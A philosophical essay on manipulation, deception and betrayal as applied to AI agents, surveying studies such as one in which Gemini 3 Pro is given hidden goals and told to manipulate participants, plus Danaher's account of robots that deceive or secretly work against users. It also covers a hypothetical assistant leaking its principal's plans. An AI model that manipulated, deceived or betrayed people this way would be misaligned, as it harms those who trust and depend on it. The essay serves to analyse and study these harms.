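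Judging harm requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Comparing people with how they were before they used a recommender system doesn't work well, because people change anyway, and often for the better, as when a news service informs them. Researchers can try to estimate how people would have changed without the system, but they must then decide whether the alternative is no recommender, a random one, or a competitor's. In a game, the payoffs show how much money A lost, but not whether its beliefs or goals changed for the worse. Some apparent manipulation is also harmless. For example, changing the default on an organ donor form can save lives, even though it relies on people's inertia.

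*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures attempts to manipulate separately from their effects. It defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, and considers the process harmful even when it fails. In nine studies, 10,101 participants rated their belief about a question of policy, finance or health before and after a conversation with Gemini 3 Pro, then made decisions with real consequences. In one version, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive. A control group read information cards instead.

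How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A changed belief also does not show that manipulation worked, because the measure includes people convinced by good arguments. The same caution applies to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective and measures its effects by shifts in belief. Studies of agents should therefore record what B tried separately from what A did afterwards.

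### Whether manipulation and deception are the same wrong

Carroll et al. and Akbulut et al. both treat deception as a special case of manipulation. This follows from the trickery test, because a false belief is a faulty state of mind. Some philosophers have argued the reverse, that all manipulation is deception. Cohen (2023) rejects both views in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* and argues that deception and manipulation overlap only partly.

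Some manipulation is done openly, without deception. In one of Cohen's examples, a mother makes her daughter feel guilty about a trivial decision, and it works even though the daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing. Radim Bělohrad has given the fullest argument that all manipulation deceives. He argues that manipulators hide their true intentions and so give their victims false beliefs about those intentions. He would classify open cases like the mother's as coercion. Cohen replies that drug companies send attractive sales representatives to charm doctors, who know why the representatives have come and prescribe the drugs anyway. It would be absurd to say that the representatives coerced the doctors.

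Cohen also denies that hiding an intention is always deception. In one example, a woman asks a neighbour who is recovering from a stroke to build her a shelf, because she knows it will restore his pride. She flatters him and conceals her motive, but she does need a shelf. Cohen says she manipulated him without deceiving him. This example is less convincing than the guilt trip, because she meant him to misunderstand why she asked, which is enough for deception on the traditional definition. Still, the guilt trip alone refutes the claim that all manipulation involves deception.

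It is harder to settle whether all deception is manipulation. *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen, 2018) distinguishes the two by how they work. Deceivers give false information to someone whose judgement is working normally, while manipulators make the judgement itself work badly. For example, one shop adds 3% for paying by card, and another charges the same prices but advertises a discount for cash. Customers wrongly conclude that the second shop is cheaper, although its sign is accurate. On this account, the second shopkeeper manipulated them into a false belief but did not deceive them.

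In *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, Krstić and Saville (2019) reject this distinction. They argue that deception under uncertainty need not add a false premise to the victim's reasoning, and that manipulation can use someone's reasoning without interfering with it. The war game in the previous section illustrates both points, since a weak signaller that defends gets what it wants because the target reasons well. Krstić and Saville conclude that deception of this kind is covert manipulation, and that overt manipulation is not deception. *Deceiving versus manipulating* also rejects Cohen's definition, arguing that it excludes clear cases of deception, and proposes one based on evidence instead.

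Cohen's main counterexample to the view that all deception is manipulation involves a grumpy man. A passer-by asks him whether a street leads to the market. He knows that it does, but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He lied, but according to Cohen he did not manipulate the passer-by, because he gave no thought to how the passer-by's mind worked and wanted nothing further from the passer-by. Cohen admits that the example is not decisive, because it relies on the idea that manipulators "pull strings". Under the trickery test, the false belief is enough to make the lie manipulative.

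Two examples show why this dispute matters. In the first, B truthfully tells A that three firms got their half back, but leaves out seven others that got nothing, because it wants A to think that B usually pays. In the second, B has noticed that A gives in to persistence. It says it will keep asking until A transfers the credit, and keeps asking. A writes in its log that B is trying to wear it down, then makes the transfer.

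| Case | Bělohrad | Krstić and Saville | Cohen (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but selective message | Manipulation and deception | Manipulation and deception | Manipulation and deception |
| Openly exploited weakness | Coercion | Manipulation only | Manipulation only |
| The grumpy man's lie | Deception, perhaps also manipulation | Manipulation and deception | Deception only |

The selective message is deceptive because it implies that the three firms were typical. If B had included the seven failures in a thousand pages of accurate accounts, expecting A to miss them, Cohen (2018) would call this manipulation but not deception. Openly exploiting the weakness was not coercion, because A could have refused without penalty. An investigator can therefore treat "A was left with a false belief" and "B bypassed A's judgement" as separate findings. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether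 a simple lie also counts as manipulation, and the answer changes neither finding.

### When the target is a language model

People give in to nagging because they are tired or want peace. Those motives probably don't explain why a language model gives in, so "bypassing reason" needs a meaning that doesn't depend on feelings. Moti Gorin's account of manipulation, as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, suggests one. A model's choice tracks reasons to the extent that it changes when relevant facts change and stays the same when only irrelevant details do. Suppose B offers A three uses for the credit, and A picks the first. If A's choice changes when the list is reordered, something other than a reason changed it, because the new order gives A no new information. The same is true if A refuses a request but agrees after the twentieth identical copy.

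Order and repetition sometimes carry information. A list may run from best to worst, and twenty requests from twenty firms are evidence of demand. The experimenter should therefore tell A that the order is random or that all the copies come from B, and check whether the order or repetition still affects A.

Even then, the result shows only that A has a weakness. B exploited that weakness if it put its favourite option first because it knew A would then pick it, but nobody manipulated A if B simply listed the options alphabetically. Having to use some order is a poor excuse for choosing one that exploits A. Noggle compares B to a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people, and who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

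The case is harder if B tries many orders and keeps whichever one works without knowing why. Michael Klenk's account would count B as a manipulator, because he defines manipulators by their disregard for whether their methods reveal reasons to the target. Noggle asks a similar question about algorithms that test different designs on users and keep those that increase engagement. He considers whether such systems manipulate only in a looser sense, and whether their designers are at fault for not taking enough care.

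Noggle's idea of acting against one's better judgement also has a rough counterpart in software. An experimenter can ask A to assess each request before deciding. If A writes each time that it should refuse, but agrees to the twentieth copy of the request, its action contradicts its stated assessment. This suggests that A acted against its better judgement, though it is no more conclusive than a written private plan.

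A target can also be manipulated while reasoning correctly, if its model of its opponent is too simple. *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that model each other to a limited depth. For example, A might model B, while B's model of A includes A's model of B. Agents with shallower models can be manipulated by agents that reason more deeply. B could cooperate just long enough for A to conclude that B is a cooperative type. Each step in A's reasoning may be sound, so looking for irrational responses to order or repetition would miss the manipulation.

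Recent studies of agents influencing other agents mostly measure persuasion in general. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) put agents in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 members and told one of them to promote a policy. After each of ten rounds, the other agents answered a seven-option question about the policy. The researchers calculated each agent's belief from the probabilities it gave the options:

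belief = Σ *pₖ*(*k* − 1)/6

*pₖ* is the probability of option *k*, and a score of 0 means full disagreement while 1 means full agreement. An agent split evenly between options 4 and 5 scores about 0.58. In the four sparser networks, 69% to 83% of agents moved at least 0.1 towards the persuader's position, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest. When a second agent argued the opposite side, average beliefs ended much closer to the model's position before the simulation.

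The agents rarely mentioned these changes in their posts, so direct measurement can reveal influence that doesn't appear in a transcript. This doesn't show that the influence was covert, because an agent can notice an attempt to persuade it without writing about it. The simulation also included each agent's current belief in that agent's self-description, which may have reinforced the changes. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current.

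It is more informative to compare how easily an agent accepts right and wrong answers. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports that persuasion between agents rose by 21 percentage points on average when thinking content was available, while susceptibility to wrong answers on objective tasks fell by up to 10 points. One would expect this if explicit reasoning helps agents respond to good arguments. If agents had also accepted more wrong answers, that would have been a warning sign.

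*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) examines influence that can't be a response to relevant reasons. Before carrying out a task, its agents either have a neutral conversation or hear arguments about an unrelated topic. For example, an agent might hear arguments about online privacy before researching treatments for diabetes. If the arguments change which medical evidence it collects, they have affected its work without giving it any reason to work differently. Whoever made the arguments manipulated the agent only if they sought that effect or, on Klenk's account, didn't care how their influence worked.

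## How to tell whether one agent betrayed another

Suppose B sincerely promised to send back half of what it made, without misleading or manipulating A. A trusted B to keep its word, but B later decided to keep all thirty dollars. A could then accuse B only of betrayal.

Betrayal clearly requires that A trusted B and that B failed A, but philosophers disagree about what else is needed. Some say B must also have plotted against A, or have been A's friend or ally. These philosophers were all writing about people. Whether a program can trust anyone or owe anyone anything is a separate question, so we assume for now that A and B can do both.

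### Violating trust without betraying it

Jackson (2000), in *The Sense and Sensibility of Betrayal*, tries to separate real betrayals from cases in which someone merely feels betrayed, using examples from Jane Austen's novel *Sense and Sensibility*. For Jackson, we trust people when we give them discretion over something we value, confident that they have the good will and competence to look after it. When they disappoint us, they have violated our trust only if three conditions hold.

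The truster must have had good grounds for trusting, even if the trust turned out to be mistaken. In *Sense and Sensibility*, Marianne Dashwood trusts Willoughby with her future happiness, and he turns out to be incapable of making her happy. But she had talked with him at length about their interests and ideas, and they had looked over the house he expected to inherit, which are sensible ways to judge a suitor. Her trust would have been unjustified if she had relied only on his handsome face and fancy clothes. If the family let her thirteen-year-old sister Margaret manage its money and she lost it all, she would not have violated their trust, even if she had sincerely accepted the job, because they had no good grounds for trusting her with it.

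The trusted party must also have accepted the trust. People do this explicitly when they make a promise and tacitly when they become someone's doctor or friend. Jackson imagines a Willoughby who keeps telling Marianne that he is determined to marry for money. She might trust him anyway, but it would be hard to say that he violated her trust by getting engaged to an heiress.

Finally, the disappointment must result from the trusted party's neglect, indifference or choice. Mrs Dashwood trusts her husband to provide for her and their daughters, but his uncle's will unexpectedly prevents him from leaving them the estate. Before Mr Dashwood dies a year later, he makes his son promise to help them. The son's wife then talks the son out of it, and the women lose their home. Mr Dashwood has not betrayed them, because he did what he could to provide for them.

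By these conditions, B did not violate A's trust if a software fault blocked the payment or if A had no good reason to trust B. The second result is harsh, because confidence tricksters look for people who trust too easily, and a victim's foolishness does little to excuse the trickster. Requiring a good reason for trust works better for cases like Margaret's, in which the trusted party tried and failed, than for cases in which it exploited the truster's poor judgement.

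Willoughby violates Marianne's trust, but Jackson calls this *abandonment* rather than betrayal. Willoughby seeks her out every day and lets her believe he is free to marry, then leaves without explanation, ignores her messages, humiliates her in public and sends her a cruel letter. He began the courtship for his own amusement, but he fell in love with her and meant to marry her. He gave her up for a rich woman after he lost his inheritance for seducing another young woman. In Jackson's view, he withdrew from the relationship without caring enough about what this would do to Marianne.

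A betrayer, in Jackson's sense, stays in the relationship and uses it to get something else. To do this, the betrayer must mislead the truster about its intentions at critical moments, and it knows what the eventual violation will do. The more of these features a violation has, the more it counts as betrayal. Because of these features, the victim also cannot tell which kindnesses were sincere and which were only useful. In *Sense and Sensibility*, Marianne is relieved to learn that Willoughby really loved her, because it means that some of his tenderness was genuine.

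On this account, B betrayed A if it planned from the start to keep everything, but abandoned A if it changed its mind an hour later. A loses the same amount either way. Jackson accepts that abandonment can hurt as much as betrayal, and he doesn't think betrayal is always worse. Spies in the Second World War betrayed Nazis by cultivating their trust to harm them, and this deserves some praise. Jackson finds it hard to imagine an abandonment that deserves praise. But someone who sincerely joins a gang of robbers and later leaves for reasons of conscience has abandoned the gang, since they withdrew from a trust they had accepted, and they did the right thing. Abandonment looks so bad in Jackson's discussion because he associates it with laziness, cowardice and indifference, which are bad reasons to withdraw.

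### What trust adds to a broken promise

Breaking a promise wrongs the person it was made to, whether or not they trusted the promiser. "But I trusted you" seems to be a further complaint, and O'Neil asks what wrong it refers to. He assumes that betraying someone's trust violates some obligation, and sets out five properties that obligation must have. Suppose Andy trusts Sara to feed his lab mice while he is at a conference.

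- The obligation is *special*. Only Sara has it, and she owes it only to Andy.
- It is *specific*. She must feed the mice, and protecting Andy from loss in some other way is not enough.
- It is *exclusive*, covering only what Andy trusts her to do. If he doesn't trust her to leave his car alone, she may wrong him by borrowing it, but she doesn't betray his trust.
- It is *trust-based*. If Andy doesn't trust her, there is no trust to betray.
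- It is *knowledge-based*. Sara can't betray trust that she doesn't know about.

O'Neil then looks for an obligation with all five properties. Suppose Sara learns that Andy is counting on her to feed the mice, though she has done nothing to encourage him. If the mice die, his dissertation will fall at least two years behind, so she may have a duty to help. But Jonathan, who also knows about the mice and could help just as easily, would have the same duty. Either could fulfil it by finding someone else to feed the mice or by warning Andy in time. This duty is therefore neither special nor specific. If Andy also expects Sara to help out of affection, only she can give him what he wants, but she doesn't owe him affection.

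The problem remains even if Sara invites Andy to rely on her. If she only tells him her plans, she has a special duty to protect him from loss, but not a specific one. A promise gives her a duty that is both special and specific, but that duty doesn't depend on his trust.

O'Neil concludes that trust creates a *second-order* obligation, which is an obligation to respect one that already exists, rather than a new obligation to do something. Friendship sometimes works the same way, since stealing from a friend violates the friend's property rights and is also disloyal. Sara's promise already obliges her to feed the mice. Once Andy trusts her to keep the promise and she knows he does, breaking it wrongs him in a second way.

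This is why an agent can betray another's trust even when it gives timely warning. If Sara calls Andy before he leaves and says she won't feed the mice after all, he can make other arrangements and may lose nothing. But she has still broken her promise, because she promised to feed the mice, not to protect him from loss. She has therefore violated her obligation to respect that promise.

O'Neil explains why trust would create such an obligation by arguing that trust can be an honour. Andy expects Sara to keep her promise because he believes she is reliably disposed to, not just because nothing happens to be tempting her to break it. Valuing an honour properly means living up to it. Trust given as a favour, as when parents lend a teenager the car without expecting the teenager to look after it, would create too broad an obligation. Gratitude for a favour rules out wronging the giver in any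 way, so on that account Sara would betray Andy's trust by borrowing his car even if he had trusted her only with the mice.

Andy can give Sara an extra obligation just by thinking well of her. O'Neil argues that this isn't unfair, because the obligation requires nothing of her that she didn't already have to do. For the same reason, the trusted party need not have invited the trust. Suppose a traveller trusts a stranger at an airport not to run off with his luggage. The stranger already has a duty not to steal it, and if she knows that he trusts her, stealing it also betrays his trust. Strangers often can't know this, because someone who leaves a bag unguarded may not have thought about theft. O'Neil suggests that they may know it only when there is an obvious temptation that the truster expects them to resist. B faced such a temptation, having thirty dollars and no penalty for keeping them,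 although A might have been gambling instead of trusting.

Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, argues that failing to do what one was trusted to do is not always betrayal. In his example, Ben has promised to harvest the crops of two friends, Albert and Andrew, while they are away. Locusts attack Ben's farm and Albert's, which is next door, and Ben is too busy fighting them off to harvest anything. Harvesting Albert's crops during the attack would have damaged them more than leaving them. Ben disappointed Albert's trust but did not betray it, because fighting the locusts served the needs for which Albert was relying on him. He therefore owes Albert only an explanation, but he owes Andrew an apology. Someone can also betray a truster while doing exactly what they were trusted to do, if they do it only because another person forced them to.

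Hinchman and O'Neil disagree less than this suggests. O'Neil could say that Ben's promise, properly understood, never required him to harvest Albert's crops during a swarm, so Ben violated no obligation that Albert's trust could add to. O'Neil also thinks Sara could wrong Andy even if she feeds the mice, by treating the inconvenience as a reason not to feed them. On either view, an investigator has to know what a promise was for. If B withholds A's half because a thief has taken over A's account, the payment records show a broken promise, but B has hardly betrayed A.

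### Friends, allies and strangers

O'Neil's account applies even to complete strangers, but Margalit (2017), in *On Betrayal*, holds that betrayal is always the betrayal of a *thick* relation. His models are family and friendship, and he extends the idea to political and religious communities. Two strangers on a beach who take turns watching each other's belongings have only *thin* trust. If one runs off with the other's things, Margalit calls this exploitation rather than betrayal.

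The thief on the beach and the thief at the airport do almost the same thing, but O'Neil says the airport thief betrays the traveller's trust. The two philosophers are partly talking about different wrongs. O'Neil distinguishes betrayals of trust from betrayals of loyalty, and either can occur without the other. The thief on the beach has no relationship with the owner that calls for loyalty, but the owner could still say "I trusted you".

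Michael Walzer, reviewing Margalit's book in The New York Review of Books, explains that betrayal in close relations comes as an "epistemic shock", because people who thought they were special to someone discover that they are not. He also notes that leaving a relationship is not the same as breaking it. Rousseau thought that citizens may leave their republic at any time except when it is in danger.

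However, Walzer thinks that betrayal is possible in thin relations too. When Britain accepted the Munich Agreement, the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, described Czechoslovakia as a faraway country about which the British knew nothing. But Clement Attlee spoke of a democratic people "betrayed and handed over to a ruthless despotism", and Walzer thinks he was right. Margalit could reply that democrats everywhere have a thick relation with one another, but then requiring a thick relation for betrayal would rule out few cases.

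Ashenden and Hess (2022) argue in *Think and thin* that Margalit's use of "thick" and "thin" to separate types of relation causes him significant problems. One is that closeness comes in degrees and can be one-sided. A spy's target may feel a deep friendship that the spy never shared, and it is unclear whether the spy had a thick relation to break.

Ashenden and Hess prefer Judith Shklar's simpler, more political account. Her definition, which Jackson quotes from *Ordinary Vices* (1984), mentions loyalty but doesn't require closeness. The betrayer must have "intentionally convinced another person of his future loyalty" and then deliberately rejected that person. Jackson objects that Shklar's own examples are much looser than her definition. They include a marriage in which one partner outgrows the other, which need not involve deliberate rejection.

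One can also argue that betrayal doesn't require intention. *The Ambiguity of Betrayal* (Mrovlje, 2023) criticises the view that betrayal is an intentional act, a view that too often underlies the demonisation of traitors after political violence. Someone who gives up their comrades' names under torture has failed people who trusted them, but has hardly rejected those people deliberately. Jackson would ask whether that person, like Willoughby, had any option consistent with the trust.

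In *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, Rowland Stout argues that betrayal differs from other breaches of trust only in being disloyal. On his account, trusting people means relying on them to do their part in a joint enterprise, such as a bank robbery or a friendship. People betray their partners when they fail to stay loyal in an enterprise that requires loyalty, which means taking one side against possible others. A getaway driver who fails to bring the car lets the gang down, but if she tells the police about the robbery, she betrays the gang. A passer-by who promises the gang to keep quiet and then tells the police breaches its trust but doesn't betray it, because he never belonged to it.

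On this view, B let A down by keeping the money. It would have betrayed A if the two had been working together against a third firm's agent, C, and B had given A's plans to C. Stout's account fits what people usually mean by a traitor, and it is often easier to show that someone changed sides than that a relationship was close. The account is less convincing about promises. Stout says that someone who promises not to spend a gift of money on drugs, and then spends it on drugs, breaches the giver's trust but doesn't betray the giver. Many people would call that a betrayal, and O'Neil's account supports them if the giver trusted the promise and the recipient knew it.

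### Whether betrayal requires deception

Only Jackson explicitly requires the betrayer to mislead the victim, but the idea appeals to others too. In an answer on the website AskPhilosophers, Leaman (2009) discusses Bob, who promised his wife Mary to give up smoking and has secretly smoked for over a year. Leaman says this is clearly betrayal, because Bob regularly does something he tells her he isn't doing, and "deception is part of betrayal". But Bob has both broken his promise and hidden this from Mary, so the example doesn't show that betrayal requires the hiding.

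Three cases show the difference between betrayal and deception. In the first, A and B have been allies against C for months, and each has sincerely promised not to help C. B then tells A that it is changing sides, and it openly gives A's plans to C. In the second, B sincerely promises to return half of what it makes from A's credit but later decides to keep everything. In the third, B has never dealt with A before and makes the same promise, but plans from the start to keep everything. In all three cases, A trusts B to keep its promise, and B knows this.

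| Account | An ally openly changes sides | B drops a sincere promise | B deceives a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson | Abandonment | Abandonment | Betrayal, if A had good grounds for trusting B |
| O'Neil | Betrayal of trust | Betrayal of trust | Betrayal of trust |
| Margalit | Betrayal, if the alliance was close enough | Not betrayal, unless A and B were close | Exploitation |
| Shklar | Betrayal | Betrayal, if promising to pay counts as promising loyalty | Betrayal, if promising to pay counts as promising loyalty |
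| Stout | Betrayal | Breach of trust only | Breach of trust only |

Jackson's conclusion about the ally is hard to accept. B gave A's plans to A's enemy, but because B hid nothing and had not built up A's trust for this purpose, his account treats the act as the same kind of wrong as Willoughby's departure. Jackson requires deception on the grounds that anyone who uses a relationship for an outside goal has to hide that goal. Spies do have to hide it, because they need the trust to last until they have what they want, but an ally who acquires the goal late and already has the plans does not.

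The story of Judas raises a different problem because Jesus knew that Judas would betray him. Stout argues that Jesus's behaviour still showed trust in Judas, even if his attitude did not, because he kept Judas as an apostle and so relied on him to be loyal. Similarly, a climber with nothing else to hold may grab a partner's hand while doubting the partner's grip. O'Neil could not call Judas's act a betrayal of trust, since Jesus did not expect Judas to be trustworthy, but could call it a betrayal of loyalty. Neither view requires Judas to have deceived Jesus.

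A victim of betrayal can be mistaken without having been deceived. When B sincerely promised to pay, it too was wrong about what it would do, so A and B shared the same false belief. Deception may seem essential to betrayal because victims have usually been wrong about what the other party would do. Walzer's "epistemic shock" is the discovery of this mistake.

Deception isn't necessary for betraying trust, and it isn't sufficient either. In the war game between a signaller and a target, a weak signaller that defends can deceive the target without betraying its trust, because the target never trusted it and only worked out the odds. Jackson describes a narrower, more calculated wrong. It is still worth identifying, because an agent that makes promises in order to exploit them is dangerous from the first message, while one that drops its promises may be safe to deal with until it gets a better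 offer.

### Whether every lie betrays trust

Some philosophers have argued that lying is wrong because it betrays trust. In a 1977 passage quoted in *Why Lying is Worse Than Trickery*, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued that someone who asserts something gives the hearer a right to expect that the speaker believes it, and that a liar violates this right. Other ways of deceiving people, such as planting a false clue, don't involve such a right. Chisholm and Feehan therefore thought lying was worse than other deception, other things being equal, and called it "essentially a breach of faith".

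Mahon's *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying* describes two later versions of this idea. Charles Fried held that an assertion includes an implicit promise that the statement is true. Paul Faulkner argued that liars want the hearer to believe what they say simply because they say it. This works only if the hearer trusts them, so the lie betrays that trust.

The main objection to Chisholm and Feehan's definition is that people can lie to someone who doesn't trust them. Suppose a robber asks where his victim keeps her money, and she falsely says that it is in the bank. On their definition, she asserts this only if she thinks the robber is justified in believing that she is being truthful. She doesn't think so, since he knows she has good reason to mislead him, so she has asserted nothing and hasn't lied. The same reasoning applies to someone who falsely tells a would-be murderer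 that the intended victim is not at home. Kenneth Kemp and Thomas Sullivan accepted that the person who misleads the murderer hasn't lied, but Fried thought that some of the cases Chisholm and Feehan excluded were justified lies.

A liar can deceive someone without betraying their trust, because a lie can work by exploiting distrust. In what Mahon calls a triple bluff, the speaker tells a falsehood to someone who openly distrusts them. The hearer suspects that the speaker is telling the truth in the hope of not being believed, and so believes the falsehood.

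More plausibly, a lie invites trust and betrays it only if the hearer trusts the speaker to be honest. A might trust B to be honest, to pay, or both, and B can betray one kind of trust without the other. Suppose B promises to return half the money while planning to keep it all, but then relents and pays. B betrayed A's trust in its honesty when it sent the message, but not A's trust that it would pay. If B instead promises sincerely and later keeps the money, it betrays only A's trust that it would pay.

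### What each account demands

If an old friend swears to keep a secret from a rival, plans all along to sell it to that rival, and does so, this counts as betrayal under all five accounts. The accounts differ on cases where some of these features are missing, because each depends on different ones.

| Account | The truster | The relationship | The trusted party | Must it deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
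| Jackson, betrayal | Has good grounds for trusting | Any in which the trusted party has accepted the trust | Uses the relationship as an instrument and knowingly violates the trust | Yes |
| Jackson, abandonment | Has good grounds for trusting | Any in which the trusted party has accepted the trust | Withdraws by choice or through neglect | No |
| O'Neil | Expects the other to respect an obligation, and thinks it reliably disposed to | Any, including between strangers, if the obligation already exists | Knows of the trust and violates the obligation | No |
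| Margalit | Belongs to the relationship | Thick, like family or friendship | Breaks the relationship, and does not merely leave it | No |
| Shklar | Becomes convinced of the other's future loyalty | No particular closeness | Intentionally creates that conviction, then deliberately rejects the truster | No |
| Stout | Relies on the other to do its part | A joint enterprise that requires taking sides | Fails to stay loyal | No |

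## Whether artificial agents can betray or be betrayed

The philosophers' accounts of betrayal assume that the betrayer can owe something and that the victim can trust. Both assumptions are open to doubt if A and B are programs. The doubts are separate because doing wrong and being wronged require different abilities, as with a newborn, who can be wronged but is not yet able to wrong anyone. Philosophers have written much more about whether people can trust machines than about whether machines can trust, so it is easier to begin with B.

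### The case against machines that betray

In 2019 a European Commission expert group proposed that people should be able to trust AI systems themselves, as well as the organisations that build and use them. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, replied that nobody can trust an AI system, which implies that such a system has no trust to betray. He gives trust five characteristics: the truster is confident that the other party will do something, believes it competent to do it, is vulnerable to what it does, may feel betrayed if it fails, and has some view of its motive. In Ryan's rational account of trust, the motive doesn't matter. In his affective account it is goodwill towards the truster, and in his normative account it is a commitment to them.

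AI systems can satisfy the first three conditions. A passenger can be confident in a competent self-driving car and is vulnerable to it. Ryan thinks AI fails the other two. He says people can be disappointed, but not betrayed, by a computer that won't start or a dog that tears up the couch, and he traces the difference to motive. In an example he takes from Potter, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they can rely on him, but he can't betray them. The rational account implies that they trust him, so Ryan concludes that it describes reliance rather than trust.

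That leaves goodwill and commitment. For Ryan, goodwill means being moved by the thought that someone is counting on you, which requires feelings. Designers may give a system motivational states, but its decisions don't matter to it. Commitment requires someone whom others can properly blame and who can judge whether to do what the truster wants. For example, someone who promised to keep a friend's secret can judge that they should tell the police if the secret is that he has a politician locked in his basement.

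Ryan also discusses Tavani's story of Johnny Bot, a robot chauffeur. Tavani orders it to drive through a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital, but it refuses, since its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani feels let down but accepts that it would be unfair to say Johnny Bot betrayed him, because its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise.

Ryan wrote about narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and set aside more general systems as speculative. Agents based on language models now do a wide range of work, and their developers don't write a rule for each decision, so Johnny Bot is a poor model for them. But versatility doesn't give a program feelings or make it a proper target for blame.

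It is also doubtful that a betrayer needs feelings. Karen Jones, whose work Ryan uses for the affective account, wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she interpreted "having a will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. A firm has no feelings, though the people in it do. If a firm can betray its customers, Ryan's argument about blame is stronger than the one about feelings. Even the argument about blame is disputed. *Trusting as a Moral Act*, a 2025 thesis, grounds trust in moral responsibility but holds that this view still applies when the trusted party is an AI.

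In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Pepijn Al reaches Ryan's conclusion by asking what trust is for. Telling a trustworthy friend "I'm counting on you" gives them an extra reason to keep a secret, which makes it less risky to depend on them. Trusting a car doesn't make it less likely to break down, and YouTube doesn't recommend better videos to people who trust it. Blame can change how a friend behaves, but not which routes Google Maps suggests. Al thinks we can also trust dogs, because they can respond to trust, and hospitals, if the people who work there respond to it.

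Al's examples are systems that are never told that somebody trusts them, but a language model can be told. If A writes that it is counting on B, the message becomes part of B's input and may make B more likely to pay. An experimenter could test this by comparing how often B pays with and without the message. Because B might respond to any plea, the experimenter would also need equally strong pleas that don't express trust. If B still paid more often when the message expressed trust, that would count against Al's claim that trust has no effect on AI systems. It would not show that B has goodwill, but an account on which people can trust dogs may not require much more than responsiveness.

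### Danaher's case for robot betrayal

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, argues that some robots can betray people. He says that a robot deceives when it sends a signal that violates the usual norms for such signals, and this serves an ulterior end, whether the robot's own or somebody else's. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about:

- *External state deception* concerns the world. A medical robot might mislead a patient about their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment.
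- *Superficial state deception* suggests that the robot has an ability or state of mind that it lacks, such as affection.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals an ability or state that it has. A robot might turn its eyes away from its user while a hidden camera keeps recording.

Critics such as Sherry Turkle worry about robots that act as if they care, because they think simulated love is never love. Danaher replies that this usually isn't deception, based on a view he calls *ethical behaviourism*. His partner can't observe his feelings directly, so she can only judge whether he loves her by how he behaves. He argues that if behaviour is the best evidence we have about other people, it should also be the best evidence about robots, whatever they are made of. Some people with much less brain tissue than usual behave like anyone else, and we don't dismiss their feelings as fake.

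This claim is about what counts as evidence of feelings, not what feelings are. To count as evidence, the behaviour has to be complete and consistent. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, and a robot that is sometimes affectionate but at other times works against its user may be a false friend.

Danaher needs this standard because he adopts Margalit's account, on which betrayal breaks a thick relation such as friendship. If a robot's signs of friendship were all fake, there would be no friendship to betray. Companion robots share their users' daily lives and build a history with them, so the relation can be thick if people may accept those signs as genuine. A robot that secretly works against its user then betrays them. A robot that serves coffee in a café has only a thin relation with its customers. Danaher acknowledges that Margalit might disagree, because Margalit suggests at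 one point that only humans have thick relations.

Behaviour is weaker evidence for language models. They learn from huge amounts of human writing, which is full of expressions of affection and loyalty, so a model could learn to produce these expressions without having either. Danaher could answer that inconsistent behaviour would expose this. But changing the prompt can change what a model appears to believe or want, and many models would therefore fail his test.

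His argument also does little to show that B betrayed A. A and B exchanged some messages and one transfer on behalf of two firms, and a market exchange is a standard example of a thin relation. Danaher thinks a robot owes loyalty to the user who shares a history with it, and he expects companion robots to deceive outsiders for their users' sake. B might therefore have been loyal to its own principal when it misled A. A clearer case of betrayal would be an assistant that worked closely with its principal for years and secretly passed the principal's plans to the company that made the assistant.

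Danaher also mentions *fiduciary* relationships, in which someone such as a lawyer or trustee owes special loyalty to a client without being a friend. Robots, or the firms that control them, might take on similar duties. This seems a better model for an agent that handles other people's money, because nobody has to decide whether the agent's friendship is genuine.

### Trust that doesn't require an agent

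Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust that people can have in objects. Climbers who trust a rope don't think about whether it will hold. People who trust an online calendar go to the events it lists without checking. On this account, Kant's neighbours trusted him if they had stopped checking whether he was on time, although Baier used them as an example of reliance without trust.

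This explains why a failure can be more than a disappointment. A violinist whose bow breaks during a concert has lost something that had become almost part of her, and she may well feel let down, though the bow owed her nothing. Nguyen's account therefore makes it easier to say that people trust machines, but not that machines betray them. It may instead direct attention to whoever controls the machine. Examining Ethics' *A Different Way of Thinking about Trust with C. Thi Nguyen* points out that people who trust their smartphones unquestioningly don't realise how vulnerable this makes them to large corporations.

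Philip Nickel has proposed an intermediate account, in which doctors trust a diagnostic system when they leave an important matter to its discretion and expect it to do its job. If it fails, they should blame its designers. One practical advantage of such accounts is that people can *distrust* a machine, which is useful when its maker's interests differ from its users'. If trust applied only to agents, people could decline to rely on software, but distrusting it would be a mistake about what kind of thing it is.

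Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees, so any reliance involves some trust. He rejects the usual view that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. The degree of trust is higher when the relying party puts less effort into monitoring, or expects to gain more because it is more confident of success.

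Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to help read X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all rely on the system appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. But Bob also studies the documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and asks an engineer to build him a special interface, so he trusts the system less than they do. Ideally, when people monitor a system less, they do so because of what it can actually do. Ferrario calls such reliance *calibrated*.

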